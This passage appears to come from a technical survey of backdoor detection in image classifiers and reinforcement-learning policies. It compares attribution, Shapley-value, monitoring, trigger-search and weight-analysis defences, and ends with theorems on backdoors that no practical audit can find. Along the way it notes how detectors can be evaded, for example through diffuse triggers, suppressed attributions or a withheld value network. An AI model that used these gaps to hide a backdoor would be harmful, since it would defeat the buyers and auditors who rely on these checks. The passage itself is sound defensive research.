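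The team computed attributions for many clean and backdoored models and trained a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. On the PDF models, this classifier reached an ROC-AUC of up to 0.99. The ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

This success is consistent with the argument that clean hybrids can hide a backdoor completely, because that argument is about the worst case, such as a cart position that never occurs in normal use. The PDF triggers consisted of values that do occur in ordinary files, so normal inputs could contain parts of them. The detector also learned from backdoored models made by the same procedure as the test models, so it could pick up any side effect of that procedure, even one that had little to do with the trigger. The figure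 of 0.99 therefore shows how well attributions can reveal a kind of attack the detector was trained on. It also applies only to detection, since the second classifier scores the whole model and doesn't identify the trigger's features.

A harder set of models classified Android apps from a collection of 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign ones. The organisers allowed triggers to use only the permissions and hardware components that an app declares, which an attacker can easily edit. They tried several existing backdoor detectors, and a classifier trained on gradients did best. Its ROC-AUC was 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on an attack called Combined Greedy, so a good detector can do little better than guessing, depending on how the attacker chooses the trigger.

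The Boston University team says that the results depend heavily on the baseline, and that the method may not work for tasks such as finding objects in images, where triggers usually leave no clear mark in the attributions. The team suggests using baselines that adapt to the input, and attributions from several layers of the network at once.

Poor calibration is another limit. TrojAI's organisers found that early detectors were reasonably accurate but gave badly calibrated probabilities, and they later made ROC-AUC their main measure partly to avoid this problem. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which is enough to compare detectors on hundreds of models. But someone who has bought a single policy needs to know how likely it is to have a backdoor if the detector gives it a score of 0.7.

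### Triggered inputs without labels

The method in *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) predates these detectors and needs no reference models. The defender has an image classifier, its weights and some clean images, and must judge each new image as it arrives. An auditor with unlabelled logs is in the same position.

MISA computes attributions for the new image with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. For most of the datasets, the baseline is a black image. An anomaly detector trained on the attributions of clean images tests whether the new image's attributions are unusual. If they are, MISA takes every pixel whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the mean and pastes those pixels into 100 clean images of other classes. If the model's prediction for at least half of these images changes to the class it predicted for the new image,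 MISA reports a trigger.

Kiourti and colleagues tested this on 409 backdoored models. Attributions to the input pixels worked well for small patches but poorly for large or diffuse triggers. Attributions to neurons in the inner layers did much better but produced more false alarms.

| Trigger | Detected from pixels | Detected from inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| 8×8 patch | 74.3% | 94.0% |
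| Patch in the centre of the image | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| Scattered pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0% | 98.8% |
| *False alarms on clean models* | 2.8% | 14.7% |

The rule of two standard deviations explains part of this pattern. Suppose the attribution is ideal, so that each trigger pixel gets the same positive value $u$ and every other pixel gets zero. If the trigger covers a fraction $p$ of the image, the mean is $pu$ and the standard deviation is $u\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A trigger pixel is then

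$$\frac{u - pu}{u\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. This exceeds 2 only if $p$ is below 20%. A trigger that covers the whole image can't pass, however strong it is. An 8×8 patch is well below the limit in the 28×28 images of handwritten digits, so its lower detection rate must have another cause, such as competition from the rest of the image.

The same rule would fail on a small control policy. In CartPole, a trigger in one of the four dimensions has $p = 25\%$. Even a perfect attribution would put that dimension only 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so MISA would not cut it out. An auditor would need a different rule for any policy with five dimensions or fewer. Moving to the inner layers avoids the problem of diffuse triggers, but the auditor then finds suspicious neurons and can't tell from them which sensors to check.

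The pasting test matters more to MISA than the search for unusual attributions. Kiourti and colleagues made the anomaly detector very sensitive, and by itself it flagged about 71% of clean images. The pasting test cut this to between 0.5% and 27%, depending on the dataset. On 23 traffic-sign models, they skipped the anomaly detector and pasted the high-attribution pixels of every image. Detection rose slightly, from 97.8% to 99.4%, and false alarms rose from 12.7% to 19.1%. So for policies as well as image classifiers, attributions are mainly useful for proposing a trigger, and the evidence comes from inserting that trigger into other inputs.

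An auditor would still have to sort through many false alarms in a long log. For triggers at a fixed place, MISA detected 97% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 15.5% of clean ones. At those rates, a log of 10,000 inputs, 100 of them triggered, would produce 97 correct reports and about 1,535 false ones. However, the correct reports would have the same trigger and target class, so the auditor could look for reports that repeat.

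Kiourti and colleagues also discuss an attacker who trains the network to keep attributions on the trigger low. They expect the extra computation and lower attack success rate to make this unattractive, but they didn't try the attack. Their attacker poisons only some of the training data. Someone who sells a finished policy controls all of the training, so this attack is a more serious concern for a buyer.

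### Shapley values for neurons

*Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2021) applies Shapley values to backdoors more directly than the work discussed so far, but its players are a network's neurons instead of its inputs. The coalition value is the attack success rate when only the neurons in the coalition remain. Neurons with high Shapley values are important to the backdoor, and the defender can remove those neurons.

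Computing an attack success rate requires a trigger, so the method first reconstructs one. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign the available clean images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the method takes that class as the target and its patch as the trigger.

It then estimates the Shapley values by removing neurons in random order and recording how much the attack success rate drops with each removal. Once the rate falls below a threshold such as 0.2, the method abandons the order and starts another. After a number of orders, it also begins to place the neurons that have looked most important early, to measure them more often. With these shortcuts, the averages are no longer over uniformly random orders, so they are better for ranking neurons than for measuring exact shares. The ranking was fairly accurate.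 Of the top 50 neurons after 50 orders, 46 were among the top 70 in an estimate from 5,000 orders.

With one clean image per class, removing about 1% of the neurons and then briefly retraining the network was enough to disable the backdoors:

| Dataset | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 0.34% | 99.02% | 98.99% |
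| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 99.57% | 0.06% | 86.05% | 85.63% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 99.60% | 0.49% | 97.03% | 96.94% |
| Faces (YouTubeFace) | 99.82% | 0.35% | 98.93% | 98.61% |

Fine Pruning, an older method, removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. It removed about 25% of the neurons, and accuracy on the small photographs fell to 35.39%. When Guan and colleagues repeated their own procedure with the attackers' real triggers, the attack success rate on traffic signs was 0.46%, almost the same as with the reconstructed trigger. The procedure therefore needed only a rough copy of the trigger.

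This is good evidence that Shapley values can identify the parts of a network that a backdoor uses, as long as the coalition value measures the backdoor itself. But another method has already done the hard part of the audit, finding a working trigger, before the Shapley calculation begins. Guan and colleagues write that finding the responsible neurons directly from clean data would be more efficient, and they leave that to future work. Their result therefore helps an auditor who has a working trigger and a few clean inputs and wants to repair the model.

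### When all the inputs are clean

*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested how much attributions reveal when no input contains the trigger. They trained 12 normal image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, and collected 24 abnormal ones, six of which had backdoors. For each model, they computed explanations of the same 50 clean images. A model's anomaly score is the average distance between its explanations and those of the normal models, divided by the average distance among the normal models themselves. They counted a model as detected if its score was higher than every normal model's.

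Integrated gradients detected one of the six backdoored models. This is little evidence that the method can detect backdoors, because a new clean model's score would exceed all 12 normal scores about once in 13 tries. If the scores were independent, six clean models would produce at least one such detection about 38% of the time. The other attribution methods detected three or four of the six backdoored models. Caricatures, which are synthetic images that show what a layer of the network responds to, detected all six. Some of these results depended on how Denain and Steinhardt measured the distance between two explanations. With other measures, the detection rate of one attribution method, guided backpropagation, ranged from 17% to 83%.

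Attributions did much better when triggers were present. Denain and Steinhardt mixed 40 normal images with 40 triggered ones and used the anomaly scores to separate them. The four attribution methods reached an ROC-AUC between 0.94 and 1.00 for every backdoor, while many of the caricatures did little better than guessing. They call this task localization, but it involves finding the triggered images, not the pixels that carry the trigger. These results are encouraging for an auditor who has logs and a dozen clean reference models. Attributions did poorly when only clean inputs were available, even though the test was easy. The normal models were unusually alike, and half of the backdoors came from poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data.

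Denain and Steinhardt cite two studies with different results on whether attribution methods can locate a trigger's pixels. In 2020, Lin and colleagues found that most of the seven methods they tested failed. In 2023, Casper and colleagues found that most methods could locate triggers approximately but didn't beat a simple baseline.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied spurious signals, which resemble backdoor triggers but arise by accident. For example, a network that estimates a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand might learn to recognise a hospital's tag instead, if the tag appears only on images of one age group. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to depend on such signals and confirmed the dependence with a measure much like the attack success rate. Adding the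 signal to other images had to change the prediction to the class that carried the signal in training at least 85% of the time, and less than 10% of the time for normal networks.

They then compared attribution maps using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. The table shows the results for integrated gradients when the signal was a tag.

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
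|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged images: dependent network's map and the tag's true position | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Tagged images: normal network's map and the tag's true position | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Clean images: dependent network's map and normal network's map | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

When the tag was present, the maps of the dependent networks highlighted it, but so did the maps of normal networks, almost as strongly for dogs. An auditor who saw only the map might wrongly flag a clean model. A normal network may still respond slightly to the tag, because the 10% limit applies only to its final predictions.

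The bottom row represents an auditor who has no triggered inputs. Adebayo and colleagues treat values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps of dependent and normal networks did differ. However, two normal networks might differ just as much, and without that comparison the auditor can't tell whether the difference is a warning sign. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested can reliably reveal a signal that the user doesn't already know about.

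They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and warned some of them that it might depend on an irrelevant signal. For networks that did depend on one, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only the predictions and 3, the middle of the scale, among people who saw attribution maps, whether or not they had been warned. The only group with a lower median, 2, had been warned and used a method that tests the network for concepts the user names in advance.

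Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, partly disagree. They object that the similarity measures are hard to interpret, and show this with attribution maps of pure noise, which scored 0.965 for highlighting a known signal, while a perfect map scored 1. They propose a test whose score is easier to interpret. For each irrelevant signal, they trained 100 networks that depended on it and 100 that did not. They then used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier to predict which kind of network had produced an explanation. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the remaining 60 networks, where 0.5 is chance. The pure-noise maps scored 0.512.

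For real attribution maps on simple images of geometric shapes, the accuracies were:

| Images explained | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked class, signal present | 0.902 | 0.958 | 0.872 |
| Other classes, signal present | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.682 |
| Marked class, signal absent | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.857 |
| Other classes, signal absent | 0.590 | 0.689 | 0.610 |

So the maps contained some information about the hidden dependence even without the signal. Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't see this information, which fits the user study by Adebayo and colleagues. The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, since Adebayo and colleagues tested what a person can learn from an explanation, while Cardozo and colleagues tested what a trained classifier can learn.

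The high accuracies for the marked class may not carry over to backdoors. A network that has learned to recognise ovals by a stripe may handle an oval without a stripe differently from a normal network, and its attribution map can reflect that. But a stealthy backdoor leaves performance on clean inputs intact, so the figures for other classes without the signal, 0.59 to 0.69, are probably a better guide. Each of those verdicts is based on a single image, so an auditor could do better by combining verdicts from many images, unless the classifier tends to make the same mistake on every image from a given network.

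The classifier learned from 140 networks whose training histories were known. A buyer who trained that many reference models for one robot would still have to guess the attacker's method well enough to imitate it.

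## Other methods for finding triggers in policies

Few buyers can train 140 reference models, and attribution may find nothing if no state contains the trigger. Some researchers instead search for inputs that make a policy fail. Others monitor the policy while it runs, or look for unusual patterns in its weights. Shapley values can then help interpret the results.

### Searching for inputs that make a policy fail

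An attacker usually implants a backdoor by heavily rewarding the target action in triggered states. Many algorithms train a value network alongside the policy to predict its return, and in a poisoned run this network learns to expect high returns when the trigger is present, although the real return is low. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *BIRD* (2023), use this mismatch to reconstruct the trigger. Their defender has the policy, its value network and a clean environment, and searches for the change $\Delta$ to the state that most increases the predicted return $Q$:

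$$\max_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[Q(s+\Delta,\ \pi(s+\Delta))\big] - \lambda_1 R_1(\Delta) - \lambda_2 R_2(\Delta).$$

The penalty $R_1$ keeps the change small, and $R_2$ penalizes differences between neighbouring entries, because most known triggers are compact patches. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each penalty. In a more general version, $\Delta$ can vary from state to state. This allows for triggers that move and for triggers that set a reading to a fixed value, since the change needed then depends on the original reading.

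The defender next runs the policy with $\Delta$ added at every step and measures the real return:

$$\varphi = \frac{\text{return with } \Delta - \text{return without } \Delta}{\text{largest possible difference}} .$$

BIRD flags the policy if $\varphi \leq -0.9$. For a clean policy, a change that raises the predicted return should also raise the real return or leave it about the same. For the CartPole backdoor of Ma and colleagues, the true trigger would give $\varphi = (8.21 - 497.89)/500 \approx -0.98$, which is below the threshold. Chen, Guo and their co-authors tested the method against three kinds of attack in ten environments and describe its detection as nearly perfect.

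BIRD detects a backdoor and approximately locates its trigger, and the defender can then fine-tune the policy to remove the backdoor. But the method depends on the value network, which a seller can withhold or replace with a clean one. The penalty $R_2$ also makes little sense for a list of sensor readings, where neighbouring entries may be a position and a velocity, so an auditor of a control policy should drop it.

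A search over single states can miss a trigger that takes several steps. *Plan2Cleanse* looks for sequences of actions with a planning method called Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible sequences, tries them in a simulator and runs more trials on branches that lower the policy's return. The defender then replays the best candidates to confirm that they work reliably. The method requires a simulator and the ability to query the policy, but no access to its weights and no clean data.

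The method found triggers more than 99% of the time in contests between simulated humanoid robots. For stealthy attacks on simulated radio networks, it raised the detection rate by more than 61.4 percentage points. It can also search for triggers in observations by treating the choice and placement of a patch as the attacker's action. In CartPole, an attacker who can overwrite one of four readings with one of 100 values has 400 choices per step and about 26 billion possible four-step sequences. The search can't try them all, so it needs some early sign of success, which partial sequences don't provide if the trigger has no effect until its last step.

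*Plan2Cleanse* counts any sequence that causes low returns as a trigger, even though a skilful opponent may also defeat a clean policy. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), an earlier method, trains a second policy to search for trigger actions. Against benign agents, this second policy could not learn any actions that caused catastrophic failure, which offers some reassurance that clean policies won't be mistaken for backdoored ones.

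*Plan2Cleanse* outputs a sequence of actions, so it locates the trigger in time but doesn't identify the state dimensions that the policy responds to. It can also suppress the backdoor during use by planning a few steps ahead whenever the opponent's actions resemble a known trigger. This raised the backdoored humanoid's win rate from 35% to 53%.

### Monitoring a policy while it runs

*BehaviorGuard* monitors only the policy's action probabilities. The defender first records the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each action's probability in clean runs. At every later step, the drift score is

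$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the present probability of action $k$. In the example policy, suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ are each high half the time, independently. The probability of pushing right then has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.158. The drift is never more than 1.6 in a clean state, but it is 14.4 in a triggered one, so a single triggered step is easy to see.

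To judge a whole run, *BehaviorGuard* combines the average drift with the share of steps whose drift is unusual. It flags the run if the combined score exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so about 5% of clean runs cause false alarms. Averaging can dilute the signal here too. One triggered step in 500 raises the example policy's average drift only from 1.00 to 1.03, so an auditor should also inspect the scores of individual steps.

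The score ignores the state, which is a serious weakness for policies that give one action a probability near 1 in every state. Suppose a policy pushes right with probability 1 in half of the clean states and 0 in the other half. The mean and standard deviation of that probability are both 0.5, so the drift is 1 at every step, with or without the trigger. The score therefore cannot show that the policy pushed right at the wrong time.

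*BehaviorGuard* also makes the stronger claim that backdoored policies show drift even without the trigger. The example policy is a counterexample, though the claim may be true of many trained networks. An auditor would need a clean policy to measure this kind of drift, because a baseline recorded from the suspect policy would already include it.

When the drift stays high for several steps, *BehaviorGuard* can replace the policy's action with the most common clean action at that time step. This suppresses the backdoor without locating the trigger. However, the replacement doesn't depend on the current state, and in CartPole the correct push at step 40 depends on which way the pole is leaning.

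In PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang use the state as well as the action. The defender collects clean episodes and fits a Gaussian process to predict the final reward. This statistical model attaches a variance to each prediction, and the variance is high for steps unlike those in the clean episodes. To test a new step before its episode is over, PolicyGuard inserts it into recorded clean episodes and averages the resulting variances, leaving out the extremes. The defender can treat the policy as a black box.

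Across seven games, the monitoring method PolicyGuard had an average ROC-AUC of 0.856 for triggers in the observations and 0.859 for triggers made of an opponent's actions. Against a set of hard-coded backdoors, it scored 0.868 and 0.878, while *PolicyCleanse* and another search method did little better than guessing.

A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.856 still makes many errors when it classifies single steps. If the scores of clean and triggered steps followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of clean steps would catch about 44% of triggered ones. It would also produce about 25 false alarms in a clean 500-step episode. Guo and Huang prove that the variance at ordinary steps approaches zero as the number of clean episodes grows, but this does not guarantee high variance at triggered steps. Rare but harmless situations can also have high variance.

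A defender with access to the weights can monitor the network's neurons. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested this in a lava world with the cross-shaped trigger. They trained one benign and one backdoored policy, and both succeeded in about 95% of episodes without the trigger. In the backdoored policy, neurons responded differently to the cross and to the real goal. The researchers then trained nine simple classifiers on the activity of 64 neurons in 10,000 clean episodes.

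These classifiers detected up to 92% of triggered episodes, with false alarms in 3% of clean ones. Someone with no triggered episodes to test on couldn't be sure which of the nine classifiers was best. The method flags episodes but doesn't locate the trigger, because an unusual neuron does not correspond to one sensor.

Vyas and colleagues also tested an earlier defence that removes the parts of an observation that don't occur in clean data. It removed a trigger consisting of a white square in the corner of the Breakout screen, but not one consisting of a missing tile in the wall, which looked like part of the game. Their results suggest that monitoring the policy's response is a better approach when the trigger looks ordinary.

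### Analysing the weights

These monitors all require the trigger to appear, but an auditor can examine the weights without running the policy. In TrojAI, a team from the International Computer Science Institute summarised each layer's weights with simple statistics, such as the minimum, mean and norm, and sometimes with the singular values of its weight matrix. The team then trained a classifier on reference models. According to Reese and colleagues, its ROC-AUC was 0.99 on the first lava world and 0.95 on Randomized LavaWorld, where scoring all the models took about 17 minutes. Another detector, a logistic regression on selected weights, reached 1.00 and 0.89 on the same two tasks.

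Reese and colleagues also analysed the detectors that did well on the later reinforcement-learning tasks. These detectors had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and limited errors in their probabilities, and could score more than half of the models.

| Task | Models tested | Qualifying detectors | Mean ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld (2023) | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory (2024) | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
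| Safety Gymnasium (2024) | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

The averages exclude weak detectors, so they measure how well good detectors worked, not what an auditor could expect from a new one. The 19 detectors for Randomized LavaWorld came from only five teams. Reese and colleagues list them by team rather than by method, and not all the teams relied on weights, so 0.989 is not a result for weight analysis.

At least one successful detector, from SRI International, used attribution. It computes the gradients (Jacobians) of the policy's action outputs and predicted values with respect to each input on a set of clean states. It then gives these gradients and a measure of the policy's uncertainty about its actions to a classifier trained on reference models. The ROC-AUC was 0.99 on the first lava world and 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld without further tuning.

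The first lava world provides the best evidence so far that attributions at clean states can reveal a backdoor in a policy. Its trigger multiplies every number in the agent's view by one constant and adds another, producing observations that never occur in normal use. Training on that trigger still affected the agent's responses to clean states. In one example, the backdoored agent lacked the negative attributions that steered a benign agent away from lava.

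However, no one designed TrojAI's backdoors to fool this detector, and a more careful attacker could still make the two policies agree on every clean hybrid. A trigger that alters all 147 inputs may also leave more traces than one that alters a single reading. The classifier's output shows only whether the policy has a backdoor, not which dimensions carry the trigger.

Weight analysis has the same limitation, and it usually also needs reference models. One method works without them by looking for an outlier in the network's last layer, where a backdoor can give its target output an unusually large sum of weights. But an outlier test needs several outputs to compare, so it can't work for CartPole, which has only two actions.

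Reese and colleagues report that backdoors are easier to find in small networks, where a backdoor requires larger changes to the weights, but harder to find in networks with far more capacity than their task needs. A control policy can be small and still have this excess capacity. For example, a CartPole policy with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has only 4,610 weights, but that is far more than it needs to balance a pole.

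### Combining these methods with Shapley values

The methods differ in how much they give an auditor to explain.

| Method | Requirements | Starting point for attribution |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Policy, value network, clean environment | A reconstructed trigger |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | Queries, simulator | An episode in which a trigger sequence works |
| *BehaviorGuard* | Action probabilities, records of clean runs | Flagged runs and steps |
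| PolicyGuard | Queries, clean episodes | Flagged steps |
| Neuron classifiers | Access to neurons, clean episodes | Flagged episodes |
| Weight statistics | Weights, reference models | None, only a reason to look further |

Suppose the auditor of the example policy has clean records from a test environment and a log of 10,000 steps, 20 of them triggered. The audit could proceed as follows.

1. **Flag suspicious states.** The auditor computes the drift score for every step and flags any above 1.6, the highest score in the clean records. This selects the 20 triggered steps.
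2. **Attribute the action.** Using a clean baseline with low $s_1$ and $s_2$, the auditor computes Shapley values for "push right" in each flagged state. Dimension $s_4$ gets between 0.60 and 0.80 every time, and no other dimension gets more than 0.15.
3. **Remove the suspected trigger.** Replacing $s_4$ with an ordinary reading lowers the probability of pushing right from 1 to between 0.2 and 0.6. Replacing any other single dimension leaves it at 1.
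4. **Insert it elsewhere.** The auditor copies the value $t$ into $s_4$ in 200 varied clean states. The probability rises to 1 in all of them. Trying nearby values then shows whether the policy responds only to $t$ or to a wider range of readings.
5. **Measure the harm.** In a simulator, the auditor runs the policy with and without the trigger and compares the returns.

Steps 2 to 4 take about 600 policy calls, not counting the nearby values. A one-dimensional scan of the same policy, with 100 values per dimension and 200 clean states, would take 80,000. The steps take fewer calls because the auditor already has a triggered state, which contains the right value. If no method flags anything, the auditor has to go back to the scan.

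Step 3 alone would have located this trigger. Step 2 matters when either of two readings is enough on its own, as with the arrow and the distance on the road sign. If $s_3$ and $s_4$ each had a Shapley value of 0.4 but replacing them one at a time changed nothing, the auditor would know to replace both at once.

The same steps can remove unnecessary parts from a reconstructed trigger. Suppose BIRD returns a patch that makes $s_1$ high, changes $s_3$ and sets $s_4$ to $t$. With the unpatched state as the baseline and $s_2$ low, the Shapley values are 0.15 for $s_1$, 0 for $s_3$ and 0.65 for $s_4$. Undoing the change to $s_1$ or $s_3$ leaves the probability at 1, while undoing the change to $s_4$ lowers it to 0.5, so only $s_4$ belongs to the trigger. For a sequence of actions from *Plan2Cleanse*, the auditor can start by treating time steps as the players, as with triggers held in memory.

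### Backdoors that no practical audit can find

An attacker can use cryptography to make a backdoor much harder to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier. No one with realistic computing power can then find an input on which the original and backdoored versions differ, even by querying both. With a secret key, the attacker can change the classification of any input by altering it slightly.

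A policy that chooses between discrete actions is a classifier, so this result limits every audit that relies on queries, including Shapley values, scans and *Plan2Cleanse*. But the limit depends on there being too many possible inputs to search. If each of a CartPole policy's four readings were rounded to one of 100 levels, there would be only 100 million states. An auditor making a million calls per second could check them all in 100 seconds, although without the original policy it might still be hard to tell which responses are malicious. With 24 such readings there would be $10^{48}$ states, far too many to check.

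At full precision, even four readings can form an enormous number of different inputs. A backdoor could use digits too fine for any physical sensor to measure reliably, but only an attacker who can alter the numbers inside the software could activate it. Rounding the readings before they reach the policy might therefore be an easy precaution for a small controller.

In their second result, Goldwasser and her co-authors prove that a backdoor in certain networks with random, untrained first-layer weights can remain undetectable even to someone with all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve. Algorithms such as PPO normally train every layer, so the theorem doesn't cover typical control policies.

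*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when defence against backdoors is possible. In its model, an attacker changes a function's output at a trigger input while leaving it the same on almost all others. The defender receives a function and an input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker can't choose the trigger, which is drawn at random from the same distribution as ordinary inputs.

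The chances of a defender with unlimited computing power depend on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Defence is possible when the attacker changes the output on a share of ordinary inputs well below $1/d$. For the CartPole network with 4,610 weights, $d$ is probably in the thousands or higher, so the backdoor would have to change the output on far fewer than one in several thousand ordinary states.

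Many policy triggers don't satisfy the theorem's assumption about random choice. For example, a cart position of −4.8 never occurs in normal use, and an attacker picks a lava cross deliberately. The theorem gives no guarantee for either trigger, though a simple range check would catch the cart position.

Christiano and his co-authors prove that, when computing power is limited, defence is feasible for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size. Large enough neural networks can represent such programs, so no efficient method can protect against every backdoor in every network. These results describe how the difficulty grows with size but don't establish how hard it is to audit one small policy.

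Christiano and his co-authors find that defence is easier than learning for decision trees. A buyer with a simple control task could therefore ask for a small tree instead of a neural network, and an auditor could read every branch. The tree may perform worse than the network, as did the trees that Qian and colleagues fitted to their Lunar Lander policies.
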